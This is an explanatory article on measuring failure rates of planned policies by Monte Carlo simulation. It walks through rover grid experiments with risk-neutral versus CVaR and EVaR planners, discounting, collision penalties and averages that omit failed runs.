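# Failure rate in Monte Carlo simulation as a test of planned policies

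## Planned policies, average return and simulated runs

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation a machine may meet. Engineers often compute the policy before the machine moves, using a mathematical model of its surroundings to find the rule with the best average result. Testers can check such a planned policy with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a random process many times on a computer and averaging the results. They run the policy repeatedly in simulated worlds that differ somewhat from the model, and the failure rate is the fraction of runs that end in failure.

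A policy with the best average in its model can still fail often when conditions differ from that model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) took a policy planned for the lowest average cost and tested it on maps with shifted obstacles. More than 120 of 400 simulated runs failed.

Counting failures is one of several ways to test a system's safety. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish it from falsification, which searches for any disturbance that makes the system break a safety requirement, and from searching for the most likely failure. A single example of failure gives a designer something to repair, but it doesn't show how often failures happen, which matters when someone has to accept or certify the system.

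### A rover, a map and a policy

Suppose a rover must cross a stretch of ground to reach a destination. The mission team divides a map of the ground into square cells and marks the cells that contain rocks. Chow and colleagues planned on a grid of this kind, and the definitions below use their settings.

The *state* is the description of the situation at one moment, here the cell in which the rover stands. The *actions* are moves to the four neighbouring cells. Because wheels slip and sensors err, an action does not fully settle where the rover ends up, so the model needs *transition probabilities*: T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a rover in state s that takes action a stands in state s′ one step later. On the grid of Chow and colleagues, the rover moves to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05, whatever the intended move. Each move costs 1, for fuel. Hitting an obstacle costs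 40 and ends the mission. (Some authors work with rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed; maximising one is the same as minimising the other.)

These ingredients, together with the discount factor explained below, make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future. If a rover climbs badly when its battery is weak, for example, the state has to include the battery charge as well as the cell.

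The costs of one run add up to its *return*. Planners often discount later costs, multiplying each by a further power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, the value used on this grid, a penalty of 1 incurred twenty steps from now counts as about 0.36. A rover that wandered forever with a penalty of 1 per step would accumulate a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the collision penalty of 40 is twice the total for never arriving. Discounting also makes it possible to compare strategies over an endless future. The textbook chapter *Exact Solution Methods* (2022) gives the example of two strategies, one earning 1 per step and the other 100. Without discounting, both sums are infinite, so they don't show that the second strategy is better, although it obviously is.

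A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state s. Unlike a route, which is a list of moves and is useless once the rover has slipped off it, a policy also covers the cells that the rover reaches only by accident.

To compute a policy from the model is to find the one with the lowest expected return, that is, the lowest mean over everything the transition probabilities allow. One standard method, value iteration, keeps a number U(s) for each cell, an estimate of the expected discounted cost from that cell onwards. All the numbers may start at zero. The computer then sweeps over the grid and replaces each one:

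new U(s) = the smallest, over all actions a, of [ C(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · U(s′) ]

For each action, the bracket adds the immediate cost C(s, a) to the discounted, probability-weighted average of the numbers in the cells where the rover might land. The smallest total becomes the cell's new number. Repeated sweeps converge on the optimal values. In each cell, the optimal policy takes the action with the smallest total under those values.

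Minimizing expected cost can favour a risky route over a longer, safer one. Suppose the short route passes a single rock and a detour takes two extra moves. If the 0.05 chance of a slip is spread evenly over four neighbouring cells, the rover hits the rock with probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125. At 40 per collision, that risk adds at most 0.5 to the expected cost, while the detour adds 2 (ignoring discounting), so the policy with the lowest expected cost drives past the rock.

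Given these costs and this map, driving past the rock is correct. But the calculation depends entirely on the *nominal model*, the map and probabilities that the planner used. If the rock is actually one cell closer, on the path, the same planned move hits it with probability 0.96.

### Two averages from the same runs

A *run* is one simulated execution of the policy. The program places the rover at its start. It then repeatedly looks up the action for the current cell, draws the next cell at random according to the transition probabilities, and adds the cost, until the rover arrives, collides or exceeds a step limit. A second run with new random numbers may turn out quite differently.

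Before the first run, the tester fixes which events make a run unacceptable. Here a collision will do. The *failure indicator* I is then 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that does not. Its mean over all the runs that could occur is the *failure probability* p:

p = E[I] = 1 · P(failure) + 0 · P(no failure) = P(failure)

*Policy Validation* (2022), a later chapter of the textbook that covers value iteration, builds its treatment of testing on this identity. It attaches a number to every possible run and takes the mean as the measure of the policy; if the number is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the mean is the collision probability. With n runs, the tester estimates p by

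failure rate = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

which is just the failed runs divided by all runs. Seven failures in 100 runs give a failure rate of 7%. The failure probability itself stays unknown and may be somewhat higher or lower.

The same 100 runs also give an average return, the usual objective. The failure rate is also an average over these runs, but of an indicator that records only whether each run failed. The return combines fuel, time and collisions into one number, using weights that the designer chose. A long detour lowers the average return, but if the rover arrives safely, the run does not count as a failure.

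The chapter *Policy Validation* compares two policies for avoiding a collision with an oncoming aircraft, one computed by optimisation and one based on simple thresholds of distance and time. Over 10,000 simulated encounters, the two policies issued warnings to climb or descend about equally often, but the optimised policy had a much lower collision rate. Comparing only the average number of warnings would have missed this difference.

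For a small grid and a known map, a computer can find p without simulation. It sets a number to 1 in every obstacle cell and to 0 at the destination, then repeatedly replaces the number in every other cell with the average of the numbers in the cells to which the policy's action may lead, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers converge to the exact collision probabilities. Sampling becomes useful when there are too many states, when the states vary continuously, or when the map is uncertain. Chow and colleagues had 80 obstacles, each of which might or might not have moved, which gives 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) patterns even without counting the directions of movement.

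### The test in outline

Simulating the rover's policy on the nominal map would mostly repeat the planner's own assumptions. *Policy Validation* therefore recommends testing a policy in environments that differ from the model used to plan it. The planning model should stay fairly simple, partly so that the policy does not depend on details that may be wrong, but the evaluation model can be as complex as the tester can justify.

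1. Compute the policy on the nominal model.
2. Freeze it. From here on, nobody adjusts or recomputes the policy.
3. Draw an altered environment at random from a stated distribution. Chow and colleagues moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, to imitate measurement errors in the map.
4. Run the frozen policy in that environment, with fresh random slips.
5. Record 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. Recording the return as well costs nothing.
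6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the number of runs chosen in advance.
7. Report the number of failures, the number of runs and the uncertainty, usually as a confidence interval, a range of failure probabilities that fit the count reasonably well.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. The rover on the ground follows a policy computed from the old map while driving among the rocks of the new one. If the program computed a new policy for each altered map, the count would measure how well the planner works with a correct map.

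Step 3 brings in a second layer of chance. Slips vary from run to run even on one map, and the maps vary too. The failure probability averages over both:

p = average, over the altered environments, of the chance that a run fails in that environment

The failure rate p therefore depends on both the policy and the distribution of environments, so a reported failure rate means little until the tester has stated the distribution. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) describes a later rover experiment in which the uncertain obstacles moved with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. That change would alter p even if the policy and grid stayed the same.

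### Planning for the bad runs: CVaR and EVaR

A planner can minimise the mean cost, which gives a *risk-neutral* policy, or give extra weight to bad outcomes, which gives a *risk-averse* one. The rover experiments compare the two types. Planning the risk-averse policies requires a number that describes the bad end of the cost distribution.

*Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose that of 100 runs, 95 cost 20 each and 5 cost 60 each. The mean is (95 × 20 + 5 × 60)/100 = 22. The CVaR at level 10% is the average over the worst 10 runs, which are the five at 60 and five of those at 20, so it is (5 × 60 + 5 × 20)/10 = 40. At level 5%, only the runs at 60 remain, and the CVaR is 60. At level 100%, the CVaR equals the mean, and lowering the level moves it toward the cost of the worst outcome.

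Chow and colleagues give the general definition, for a random cost Z and a level α:

CVaR at level α = the smallest value, over all numbers w, of [ w + (1/α) · E[max(Z − w, 0)] ]

In the example, with α = 0.1, w = 20 gives 20 + 10 × (0.05 × 40) = 40, and every other w gives more; w = 30, for instance, gives 45. The formula looks like a roundabout way to average ten numbers, but it avoids the error in a simpler method, which finds the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed and averages all runs at or above it. Here that cut-off is 20 and every run costs at least 20, so the simpler method averages all the runs and returns 22 instead of 40. It works only if no lump of probability sits exactly at the cut-off, and simulated costs on a grid often form such lumps.

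*Entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR) is an upper bound on CVaR at the same level, so it is a more cautious measure. Ahmadi and colleagues compute it as the smallest value of (1/ζ) · log(E[exp(ζZ)]/α) over all ζ > 0. For any distribution of costs, mean ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. In the example, at level 10%, the mean is 22, CVaR is 40 and EVaR is about 55.

All three are measured in units of cost, so they depend on the cost that the designer assigns to a collision. Suppose the five high-cost runs are the collisions, and the designer raises the cost of each from 60 to 100. The mean rises from 22 to 24 and the CVaR at 10% from 40 to 60, although the rover's behavior is the same in every run. The failure rate stays at 5%.

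## The rover experiments that counted collisions on altered maps

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers at Stanford, the Technion, the California Institute of Technology and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a series of small simulated tests on altered maps. Each test follows the outline above with little variation and shifts some obstacles by one cell. In every test, the risk-neutral policy failed more often than the risk-averse ones, in one case more than twenty times as often. The strength of this evidence depends on details of the set-up, some of which the papers omit or state in two different ways.

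### The 400-run test of 2015

Chow and colleagues used a grid of 64 by 53, or 3,392 cells. They report 3,312 states, 80 fewer than the number of cells, so each of the 80 obstacles evidently fills one cell and only about 2% of the ground is impassable. The rover starts at (60, 50) and has to reach (60, 2), at least 48 moves away. The collision penalty of 40 is a compromise, because a larger one would discourage collisions more strongly but require more computation.

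They planned a risk-neutral policy and a policy that minimises CVaR at level 0.11. Ordinary value iteration cannot produce the CVaR policy, because CVaR depends on the worst 11% of whole runs, and whether a run is among them depends partly on what has already happened. The algorithm adds a number y to the state, which is the worst fraction of the remaining outcomes that the policy takes into account. It starts at 0.11 and changes after every move. If the rover slips toward an obstacle, y rises, because more of the possible continuations now belong to the worst 11% of runs. After a good step, y falls, and the policy guards against rarer and worse continuations. The policy gives an action for each combination of cell and y. The computer stored values at 21 settings of y and interpolated between them, which took about two hours.

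With a shift probability of 0.5, about 40 of the 80 rocks were in the wrong place on a typical test map. Chow and colleagues drew 20 such maps and made 20 runs on each. Runs on the same map tend to fail together, so these 400 runs give less information than runs on 400 separate maps would. The risk-neutral policy failed in a little over 120 runs, or more than 30%, and the CVaR policy failed in 5, or 1.25%.

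A few close passes are enough to produce a failure rate of 30%, even on such open ground. If the four directions are equally likely, a rock beside the path moves onto it with probability 0.5/4 = 0.125. A route that passes three rocks at a distance of one cell then has a rock on it in 1 − 0.875³ = 33% of maps, and a rover with a frozen policy drives into that rock almost every time.

Successful runs under the CVaR policy appear to have been about a fifth longer than those under the risk-neutral policy, although their average cost was only 4% higher (18.878 against 18.137) and Chow and colleagues describe the safer routes as slightly longer. These costs must be discounted, because a trip of at least 48 moves at a cost of 1 each cannot total 18. A run of n moves has a discounted cost of (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05, which gives about 46 moves for the risk-neutral policy and 56 for the CVaR policy. These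 lengths are approximate, because 46 moves is two fewer than the shortest possible route, so some detail of the start or the accounting must differ from the description. Both averages also leave out the failed runs, so neither is the mean cost that the risk-neutral planner minimised.

Avoiding crashes can add much more to the average cost of a run. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (2018) includes a similar count on a 50 by 50 grid with 300 obstacle cells, but the runs took place on the same map that the planner had used. Its cautious policy is based on prospect theory, a psychological model of choice in which people overweight small probabilities. Under the weighting function used here, a 5% chance counts as about 26%. Over 500 runs, the risk-neutral policy crashed 41 times and the cautious one 6 times, while the average cost of a successful run rose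 by half, from 38.137 to 57.638. Random slips caused all of these crashes, since the map contained no errors. How often slips happened is unclear, because the paper gives the chance of reaching the intended cell as 0.2, which would mean a slip on four moves in five and may be a mistake for 0.8.

### Smaller grids with a few uncertain obstacles

Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty*, adapted the test of Chow and colleagues to a rover that cannot see the whole map and learns only whether the cell ahead holds an obstacle. On a 10 by 10 grid with 15 obstacles of various shapes, the altered scenarios shifted obstacles and the destination with probability 0.2. In 100 scenarios, the policy labelled risk-neutral failed 43 times and the risk-averse policy 3 times. The "risk-neutral" policy minimised CVaR at level 0.9 instead of the mean, so it was already slightly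 cautious. The paper does not define a failure. Driving to the old destination probably did not count as one, because the destination must have moved in roughly 20 of the 100 scenarios and the risk-averse policy failed in only 3.

In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi and colleagues let the rover fully observe its position and the nominal map, and move diagonally. Obstacles covered a quarter of each grid. During the test, only 3, 6 or 9 single-cell obstacles, depending on grid size, could shift, each with probability 0.2. They ran each policy 100 times.

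Their planner handles risk differently from that of Chow and colleagues. It uses a *nested* risk measure, which applies CVaR or EVaR again at every step, to the risk of what follows:

V(s) = the smallest value, over all actions a, of [ c(s, a) + γ · ρ(V(s′)) ]

Here ρ is the mean, CVaR or EVaR over the next cell s′. With the mean, the formula is value iteration for the risk-neutral policy. With CVaR at level 0.15, the level in these experiments, the planner treats a slip of probability 0.05 that leads somewhere worse as if its probability were 0.05/0.15, or one third. It makes the same adjustment at every step. A nested CVaR is therefore more cautious than a CVaR of the total cost at the same level, and the two groups' "CVaR" results are for different objectives.

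The results follow. In each cell the planner's computed value comes before the failure rate.

| Grid | Uncertain obstacles | Expected cost | CVaR, level 0.15 | EVaR, level 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 5.10; 9% | ≥ 7.76; 1% | ≥ 7.99; 0% |
| 15 × 15 | 6 | 7.53; 18% | ≥ 9.22; 3% | ≥ 11.04; 0% |
| 20 × 20 | 9 | 8.98; 21% | ≥ 12.76; 5% | ≥ 15.28; 2% |

The alterations were much milder than those of 2015. With three uncertain obstacles, each with a 0.2 probability of shifting, a random draw leaves the planner's map unchanged in 0.8³ = 51% of cases. With nine, it does so in 13% of cases. The rise from 9% to 21% does not show that the planner performs worse on larger grids, since those grids also had more uncertain obstacles and presumably longer routes.

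At this scale, the risk-averse policies were quick enough to compute to be practical. They took 3.2 to 10.5 seconds, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 seconds for the expected-cost policies.

### The 2021 extensions

*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper by the same team, raised the shift probability to 0.3 and added a 30 by 30 grid with 12 uncertain obstacles. The rover reaches the intended cell with probability 0.7 and otherwise lands in another adjacent cell. The paper also compares two levels of caution, 0.7 and 0.2. At level 0.7, if every slip leads somewhere worse than the intended move, nested CVaR treats the 0.3 chance of a slip as 0.3/0.7, or 43%. At level 0.2, the worst fifth of the next positions may consist entirely of slips, so the planner may ignore the intended outcome.

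The same paper repeats the test for a rover that cannot determine the obstacle cells directly. Next to an obstacle, it identifies the true position with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets a reading that points to a nearby cell. Its policy is a controller with a small memory, of at most six internal states, which it updates after each observation. The failure rates, again out of 100 runs per policy, were:

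| Grid | Expected cost | CVaR, 0.7 | CVaR, 0.2 | EVaR, 0.7 | EVaR, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 11% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 15 × 15 | 23% | 18% | 5% | 11% | 3% |
| 20 × 20 | 33% | 19% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| 30 × 30 | 41% | 32% | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| 10 × 10, partly observed | 15% | 9% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 × 20, partly observed | 37% | 22% | 16% | 11% | 6% |

Many of the individual differences, such as 3% against 1%, are too small to mean much with 100 runs. The overall pattern is more convincing, because lowering the level reduced the failure rate for both risk measures in every row, and EVaR always had fewer failures than CVaR at the same level. The most cautious policy still failed in one out of ten runs on the largest grid.

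*Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) reports the highest failure rates in the series. Its planner does not discount, so a late collision counts as much as an early one. The grids measured 4 by 5, 10 by 10 and 10 by 20, with 2, 4 and 8 uncertain obstacles respectively and a shift probability of 0.2. The expected-cost policy failed in 39%, 46% and 58% of runs, and the CVaR policy at level 0.7 failed in 14%, 19% and 21%. At level 0.3, the CVaR policy's failure rate on the smallest grid fell to 10%.

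Ahmadi and colleagues conclude from such results that expected cost describes performance over many runs but may not be practical for mission-critical decisions, where a single large deviation can end the mission. They consider CVaR, and especially EVaR, more reliable.

The experiments show that minimising one particular average, on a map that was slightly wrong, produced risky routes. They do not show that averages mislead someone who has only one rover, since a failure rate is itself an average over many runs. The planner also treats a collision as no worse than five extra moves, because the penalties for a collision and a move are 5 and 1 in the shortest-path experiment and 10 and 2 in the extension. A risk-neutral policy with these penalties will rightly accept a good deal of danger to avoid a long detour. If a collision really ends the mission, the penalties do not reflect what the mission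 team wants. None of these experiments includes a risk-neutral policy with a heavier collision penalty, or one that the planner computed from an average over shifted maps, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement requires a risk measure.

### What the tables leave out

The value column reports different measures for different policies. On the 10 by 10 grid of the constrained experiment, 5.10 is a mean cost, while 7.76 and 7.99 are lower bounds on a nested CVaR and a nested EVaR, so the differences between them do not show how much safety raised the cost. A more cautious measure gives a higher number even for an identical policy, as in the earlier example of 100 runs. The tables do not include the mean cost of the risk-averse policies, so the effect of safety on mean cost is unknown.

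The bounds also don't reliably show which objective is larger. Ahmadi and colleagues write that their computed values follow the order mean ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. But on the 20 by 20 grid of the extension, at level 0.2, the bound is 25.63 for CVaR and 24.08 for EVaR. The true values may still follow the order, since one bound can be further below its true value than the other.

#### Collisions without arrivals

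The papers from 2020 onwards count collisions but do not report how many rovers reached their goal, so a rover that avoided collisions would have a failure rate of 0% even if it never got there.

This possibility matters in the constrained experiment. In Ahmadi and colleagues' description, the cost function adds 10 for hitting an obstacle, while fuel, at 2 per move, counts only toward a separate budget. Even endless driving uses a discounted total of only 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, so the budgets of 50 on the smallest grid and 200 on the largest could never limit the rover. On those two grids, the stated objective gives it no reason to go to its destination. The budget on the middle grid was 10, enough for only five moves. A missing zero would explain that figure, since 100 would fit between 50 and 200, although the extension repeats the 10. The actual program may have included moves in the cost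 function after all, because Ahmadi and colleagues observe that the expected-cost actions head for the goal. Without an arrival rate, it is unclear whether the 0% for EVaR means that the rover reached its destination safely or never made the trip.

The expected cost of 5.10 is also hard to explain. If only collisions are penalized, at 10 each, it implies at least 0.51 collisions per run on the nominal map. Yet only 9% of runs failed, and those runs were on altered maps, which should be more dangerous. Both figures can be right only if failed runs averaged about six collisions each. If each move also adds 2, a total of 5.10 allows fewer than three moves, which is very few for a trip across a 10 by 10 grid.

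#### Runs or collisions

The failure rate would also be ambiguous if one run could include several collisions. Ahmadi and colleagues define it as "the number of times a collision has occurred during a run", which could mean the number of runs with at least one collision or the total number of collisions. The two are equal if the first collision ends the run, as it does in Chow and colleagues' experiment.

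In the extension, a collision apparently does not end the run. If a run ended at its first collision, after n moves, its discounted cost would be 40 · (1 − 0.95ⁿ) for fuel plus 10 · 0.95ⁿ for the collision, a total that is always below 40. Neither CVaR nor EVaR can exceed the largest possible cost. But on the 30 by 30 grid at level 0.2, the lower bounds are 44.83 for CVaR and 63.04 for EVaR, so the planning model must allow the rover to continue after a collision. The table gives its rates out of 100 simulations, so they probably count failed runs. If they count collisions instead, the share of failed runs would be lower than the published rate wherever a rover hit more than one obstacle in a single run.

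#### Slips, shifts and the number of maps

No paper in the series that tested policies on an altered map also gives their failure rate on the unaltered map, so we can't tell how many failures came from shifted obstacles and how many from slips that would have happened anyway.

Rough calculations conflict on whether shifted obstacles explain most of the collisions. For the extension, suppose that every uncertain obstacle is next to the expected-cost route and would block it by moving in only one of eight directions. Each then has a probability of 0.3/8 = 0.0375 of blocking the route, so 3, 6, 9 and 12 such obstacles give failure rates of 11%, 20%, 29% and 37%, close to the published 11%, 23%, 33% and 41%. The agreement may be a coincidence. If shifts do explain nearly all the failures, slips must have caused very few collisions, which is surprising when three moves in ten go astray and obstacles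 fill a quarter of the grid.

Obstacle shifts alone cannot explain the failure rate on the smallest grid in the shortest-path experiment. With two uncertain obstacles and a shift probability of 0.2, at least one obstacle moves in 1 − 0.8² = 36% of random maps, but the expected-cost policy failed in 39% of runs. Unless nearly every shift led to a collision, slips must account for a large part of the failures. Another hundred runs on the nominal map would have measured their contribution.

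These calculations assume a new map for each run. Chow and colleagues report using 20 maps with 20 runs on each, but the later papers do not give the number of maps used for their 100 runs. If all 100 runs used one altered map, the rate would apply only to that map.

The test distribution for the partly observed rover is unclear. Ahmadi and colleagues report 8 uncertain obstacles on the 10 by 10 grid and 16 on the 20 by 20 grid in their text, but 3 and 9 in their table. The text also sets the risk level at 0.15, while the table gives results for 0.7 and 0.2. With a shift probability of 0.3, an average of about five rocks would be in the wrong place if there were 16 uncertain obstacles, and fewer than three if there were 9. The expected-cost policy's 37% failure rate could have come from either test.

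## Why a good average can go with frequent failure

In the rover experiments, the policy with the lowest expected cost on the planner's map was also the one that collided most often on the altered maps. A policy can have a good average and still fail often for at least five reasons. The designer may have set the penalty for failure too low, or discounted it because failure comes late. The reported average may leave out the failed runs, or come from a model that no longer matches the terrain. An average over many tasks can also hide a few on which the policy fails repeatedly. All but the last affected the 2015 test by Chow and colleagues. Each of the five needs a different fix.

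### The penalty as a price on failure

Suppose a team can send a rover along either of two routes. Route A returns 100 when the rover arrives, but 5% of trips fail, with a return of −100. Route B is longer and returns only 88, but just 0.1% of trips fail, again with a return of −100. The mean returns are:

A: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90

B: 0.999 × 88 − 0.001 × 100 = 87.8

Route A has the higher mean but fails fifty times as often as route B. Over 20 missions, the chance of no failure is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 on route A and 0.999²⁰ = 0.98 on route B.

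How large would the penalty have to be for route B to win? Let R be the return of a successful trip, p the failure probability and L the loss assigned to a failure. The mean return of a route is then (1 − p)R − pL. Setting the two means equal and solving for L gives the break-even penalty:

L* = [(1 − p_A) · R_A − (1 − p_B) · R_B] / (p_A − p_B)

With these numbers, L* = (95 − 87.912)/(0.05 − 0.001), or about 145. The numerator is the extra return per mission from route A's successful trips, and the denominator is the extra failures per mission. L* is therefore the return gained for each additional failure, so a designer who sets the penalty at 100 has in effect decided that an extra 145 units of return are worth one more lost rover.

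The break-even penalty also depends heavily on how much the safe alternative returns. If route B returned 95 instead of 88, L* would fall to about 2, and almost any penalty would be enough to favor B.

Designers rarely seem to choose deliberately how much a failure counts against the score. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on cars that learn to drive by collecting rewards. Of the nine reward functions for which they could make the comparison, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway through its drive than to one that stays parked.

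They also worked out what crash rate each reward function would accept. Let q be the fraction of trips that succeed. The indifference point is the q at which driving and staying parked have the same mean:

return for staying parked = q · (return for success) + (1 − q) · (return for a crash)

In the two-route example, if staying at home returns 0, the indifference point is q = 0.5. A rover could fail on almost half its trips and setting out would still have a positive mean return. Knox and colleagues converted the indifference point of each of the nine reward functions into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident data. Even for the strictest function, the indifference point was a crash rate about 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

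The figure for drunk teenagers is rough, because Knox and colleagues obtained it by applying a 37-fold risk to the ordinary rate for that age group. One of the nine reward functions also came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But neither point explains much of the factor of 2,000.

One practical argument for small penalties is that, with a realistic penalty, a learning program that drives badly at first may score best by not moving, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. The argument is even weaker for a planner that computes its policy from a model, since value iteration does not get stuck in this way.

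Eight of the teams in the survey told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards. All eight had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Weights chosen this way depend on the algorithm and the test conditions, and may have very little to do with how bad a crash is.

### Discounting and late failures

On the 2015 grid, each move costs 1, a collision costs 40 and the discount factor is 0.95. A rover that collides at step t has by then spent 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ) on moves, and the discounted collision adds 40 × 0.95ᵗ. The whole run therefore costs

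20 + 20 × 0.95ᵗ

A run's discounted cost is 39 if it ends in a collision on the first move and 22.6 if the collision comes at step 40. Successful runs under the risk-neutral policy cost 18.1 on average, so the early collision is about 21 worse than arriving and the late one only about 4 worse, although the mission has ended in both cases. A cost at step 45 already counts for less than a tenth of its undiscounted value, even though Chow and colleagues give an effective horizon of 200 steps.

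Discounting is most harmful when a precaution carries an immediate penalty and the failure it prevents is far in the future. After 72 steps, the discounted penalty for a collision is smaller than the penalty of 1 for a single move. A planner with these settings would not use two units of fuel now to prevent a collision that is certain to happen 72 steps later.

The indifference test of Knox and colleagues shows that this rover can crash surprisingly often before setting out becomes worse than never arriving. Wandering forever without arriving has a cost of 20, a crash about halfway, at step 24, has a cost of 25.8, and a trip that arrives has a cost of 18.1. Setting out therefore has the lower mean cost as long as fewer than 24% of trips end in such a crash, since (20 − 18.1)/(25.8 − 18.1) is about 0.24.

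Dropping the discount factor, however, would give the rover a reason to drive straight into a nearby rock. The destination is at least 48 moves away, so an undiscounted trip would incur a total penalty of at least 48, compared with 41 for a collision on the first move. Chow and colleagues set the collision penalty at 2/(1 − 0.95), where 0.95 is the discount factor, so a designer who changes one has to reconsider the other. Knox and colleagues made their own calculations without discounting, which they describe as the generally accepted choice for tasks that end. Most of the papers they reviewed used discounting anyway because it helps the learning algorithm.

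### Averages that leave out the failures

Chow and colleagues published average costs for successful runs only, so the policy that failed more than 120 times looks 4% better than the one that failed 5 times.

In the two-route example, the averages count only successful trips, so they are 100 and 88 whatever the failure probabilities are. Route A could fail on 99 trips out of 100 and still have an average of 100.

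Leaving out failures can also distort the comparison of efficiency that such an average is supposed to provide. Suppose half the maps are easy, with a cost of 15 for any policy, and the other half are hard. A careful policy completes the hard maps at a cost of 25, while a reckless one always crashes on them. Over successful runs, the careful policy averages 20 and the reckless one averages 15. Their costs are identical on every map where both arrive, so the reckless policy's average is lower only because it excludes the hard maps.

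A measure that leaves out failures can also look good when failures are frequent. Majhor and Bos (2025), in *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain*, simulated 30,000 drives by a small off-road vehicle over rough ground, each to a goal 35 metres away in a straight line. They tested 20 combinations of planner settings, with 1,500 drives for each. The settings with the shortest median path, 2.5 metres longer than the straight line, succeeded in only 94% of drives. The most reliable settings failed in 3 of 1,500 drives, but their median path was 8.1 metres longer than the straight line. The settings with the most failures, 102, were among the fastest at planning.

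Majhor and Bos knew this and rejected the shortest-path settings because of their success rate. To rank the alternatives they used a score:

score = 1 − failure rate − (median extra distance)/35 − (interquartile range of extra distance)/35

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values. The score also penalizes failures, with one additional percentage point counting as much as 35 centimetres of median path length. The settings chosen as best overall score about 0.72 and failed in about 2% of drives. The most reliable settings score about 0.50 but failed roughly a tenth as often. Accepting more failures for a better score may be sensible for a research vehicle that someone can walk over to and turn upright, but it would be an odd choice for a vehicle with a passenger.

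### A mean computed on the wrong map

A planner's expected cost is a mean computed under the nominal model. Errors in that model do more harm to an optimised policy than to one chosen at random, because the planner searches for policies with low expected cost, including those whose expected cost is low only because the model is wrong.

Chow and colleagues didn't report the mean cost over all runs on the altered maps in their 2015 experiment, but it can be estimated from the published figures with two assumptions. The first is that the reported averages are discounted, which fits the length of the trip only roughly. The second is that all collisions under both policies came at the same step, since the timing of collisions wasn't reported. In the table, "over 120" failures is counted as 121.

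| Runs included | Risk-neutral policy | CVaR policy | Risk-neutral compared with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 18.1 | 18.9 | 4% lower |
| All runs, collisions at step 5 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 23% higher |
| All runs, collisions at step 20 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 10% higher |
| All runs, collisions at step 40 | 19.5 | 18.9 | 3% higher |

For collisions at step 20, for example, the risk-neutral figure is (279 × 18.137 + 121 × 27.17)/400 = 20.9.

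When the failed runs are included and the costs are calculated from the altered maps, the mean ranks the two policies correctly. It would rank them wrongly only if the collisions came after about step 66, and by then the rover should have arrived. So the error in this experiment came from the map and the choice of runs much more than from averaging itself.

But the difference between the policies looks smaller in the mean. One failed 24 times as often as the other, yet their mean costs differ by only about 10% if collisions came at step 20. Someone comparing 20.9 with 19.0 might well consider the policies nearly equivalent and choose between them on other grounds.

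The 20.9 is also higher than 20, the cost of never arriving. If the collisions came before about step 30, the risk-neutral policy did worse on the altered maps, by the planner's own measure, than a rover that wandered forever, and the nominal calculation would not have revealed this.

The correct ranking also depends on the discounting. If successful runs took about 46 moves under the risk-neutral policy and 56 under the CVaR policy, and collisions came at step 20, the undiscounted mean costs would be about 50 and 56. The risk-neutral policy would then rank first despite failing in 30% of runs, and the collision penalty would have to rise from 40 to about 60 to reverse that. Discounting reduces the cost of a late collision, but it also reduces the cost of the last few moves of a detour, and here the second effect was larger.

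### Easy tasks that hide hard ones

In the off-road study, 694 of the 30,000 drives failed, for an overall success rate of 0.98. The study covered 15 missions, each with its own start and goal, and simulated each mission 2,000 times. One mission failed in 161 drives (8%), while another failed in two.

The worst mission supplied one fifteenth of the drives and 23% of the failures. Without it, the overall failure rate would fall only from 2.3% to 1.9%. But an operator who drives that route every day would face a failure rate of 8%, more than three times the overall rate. Even the 8% is an average over 20 combinations of settings, some of which may do much worse on that route. Majhor and Bos also had no failures in 30 field trials, which would happen about half the time if the true failure rate were 2.3%.

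A pooled rate is a weighted average. If mission m makes up a share w_m of all drives and fails with probability p_m, then

pooled failure probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Majhor and Bos gave every mission the same weight, which is a reasonable choice for a study but will rarely match anyone's actual use.

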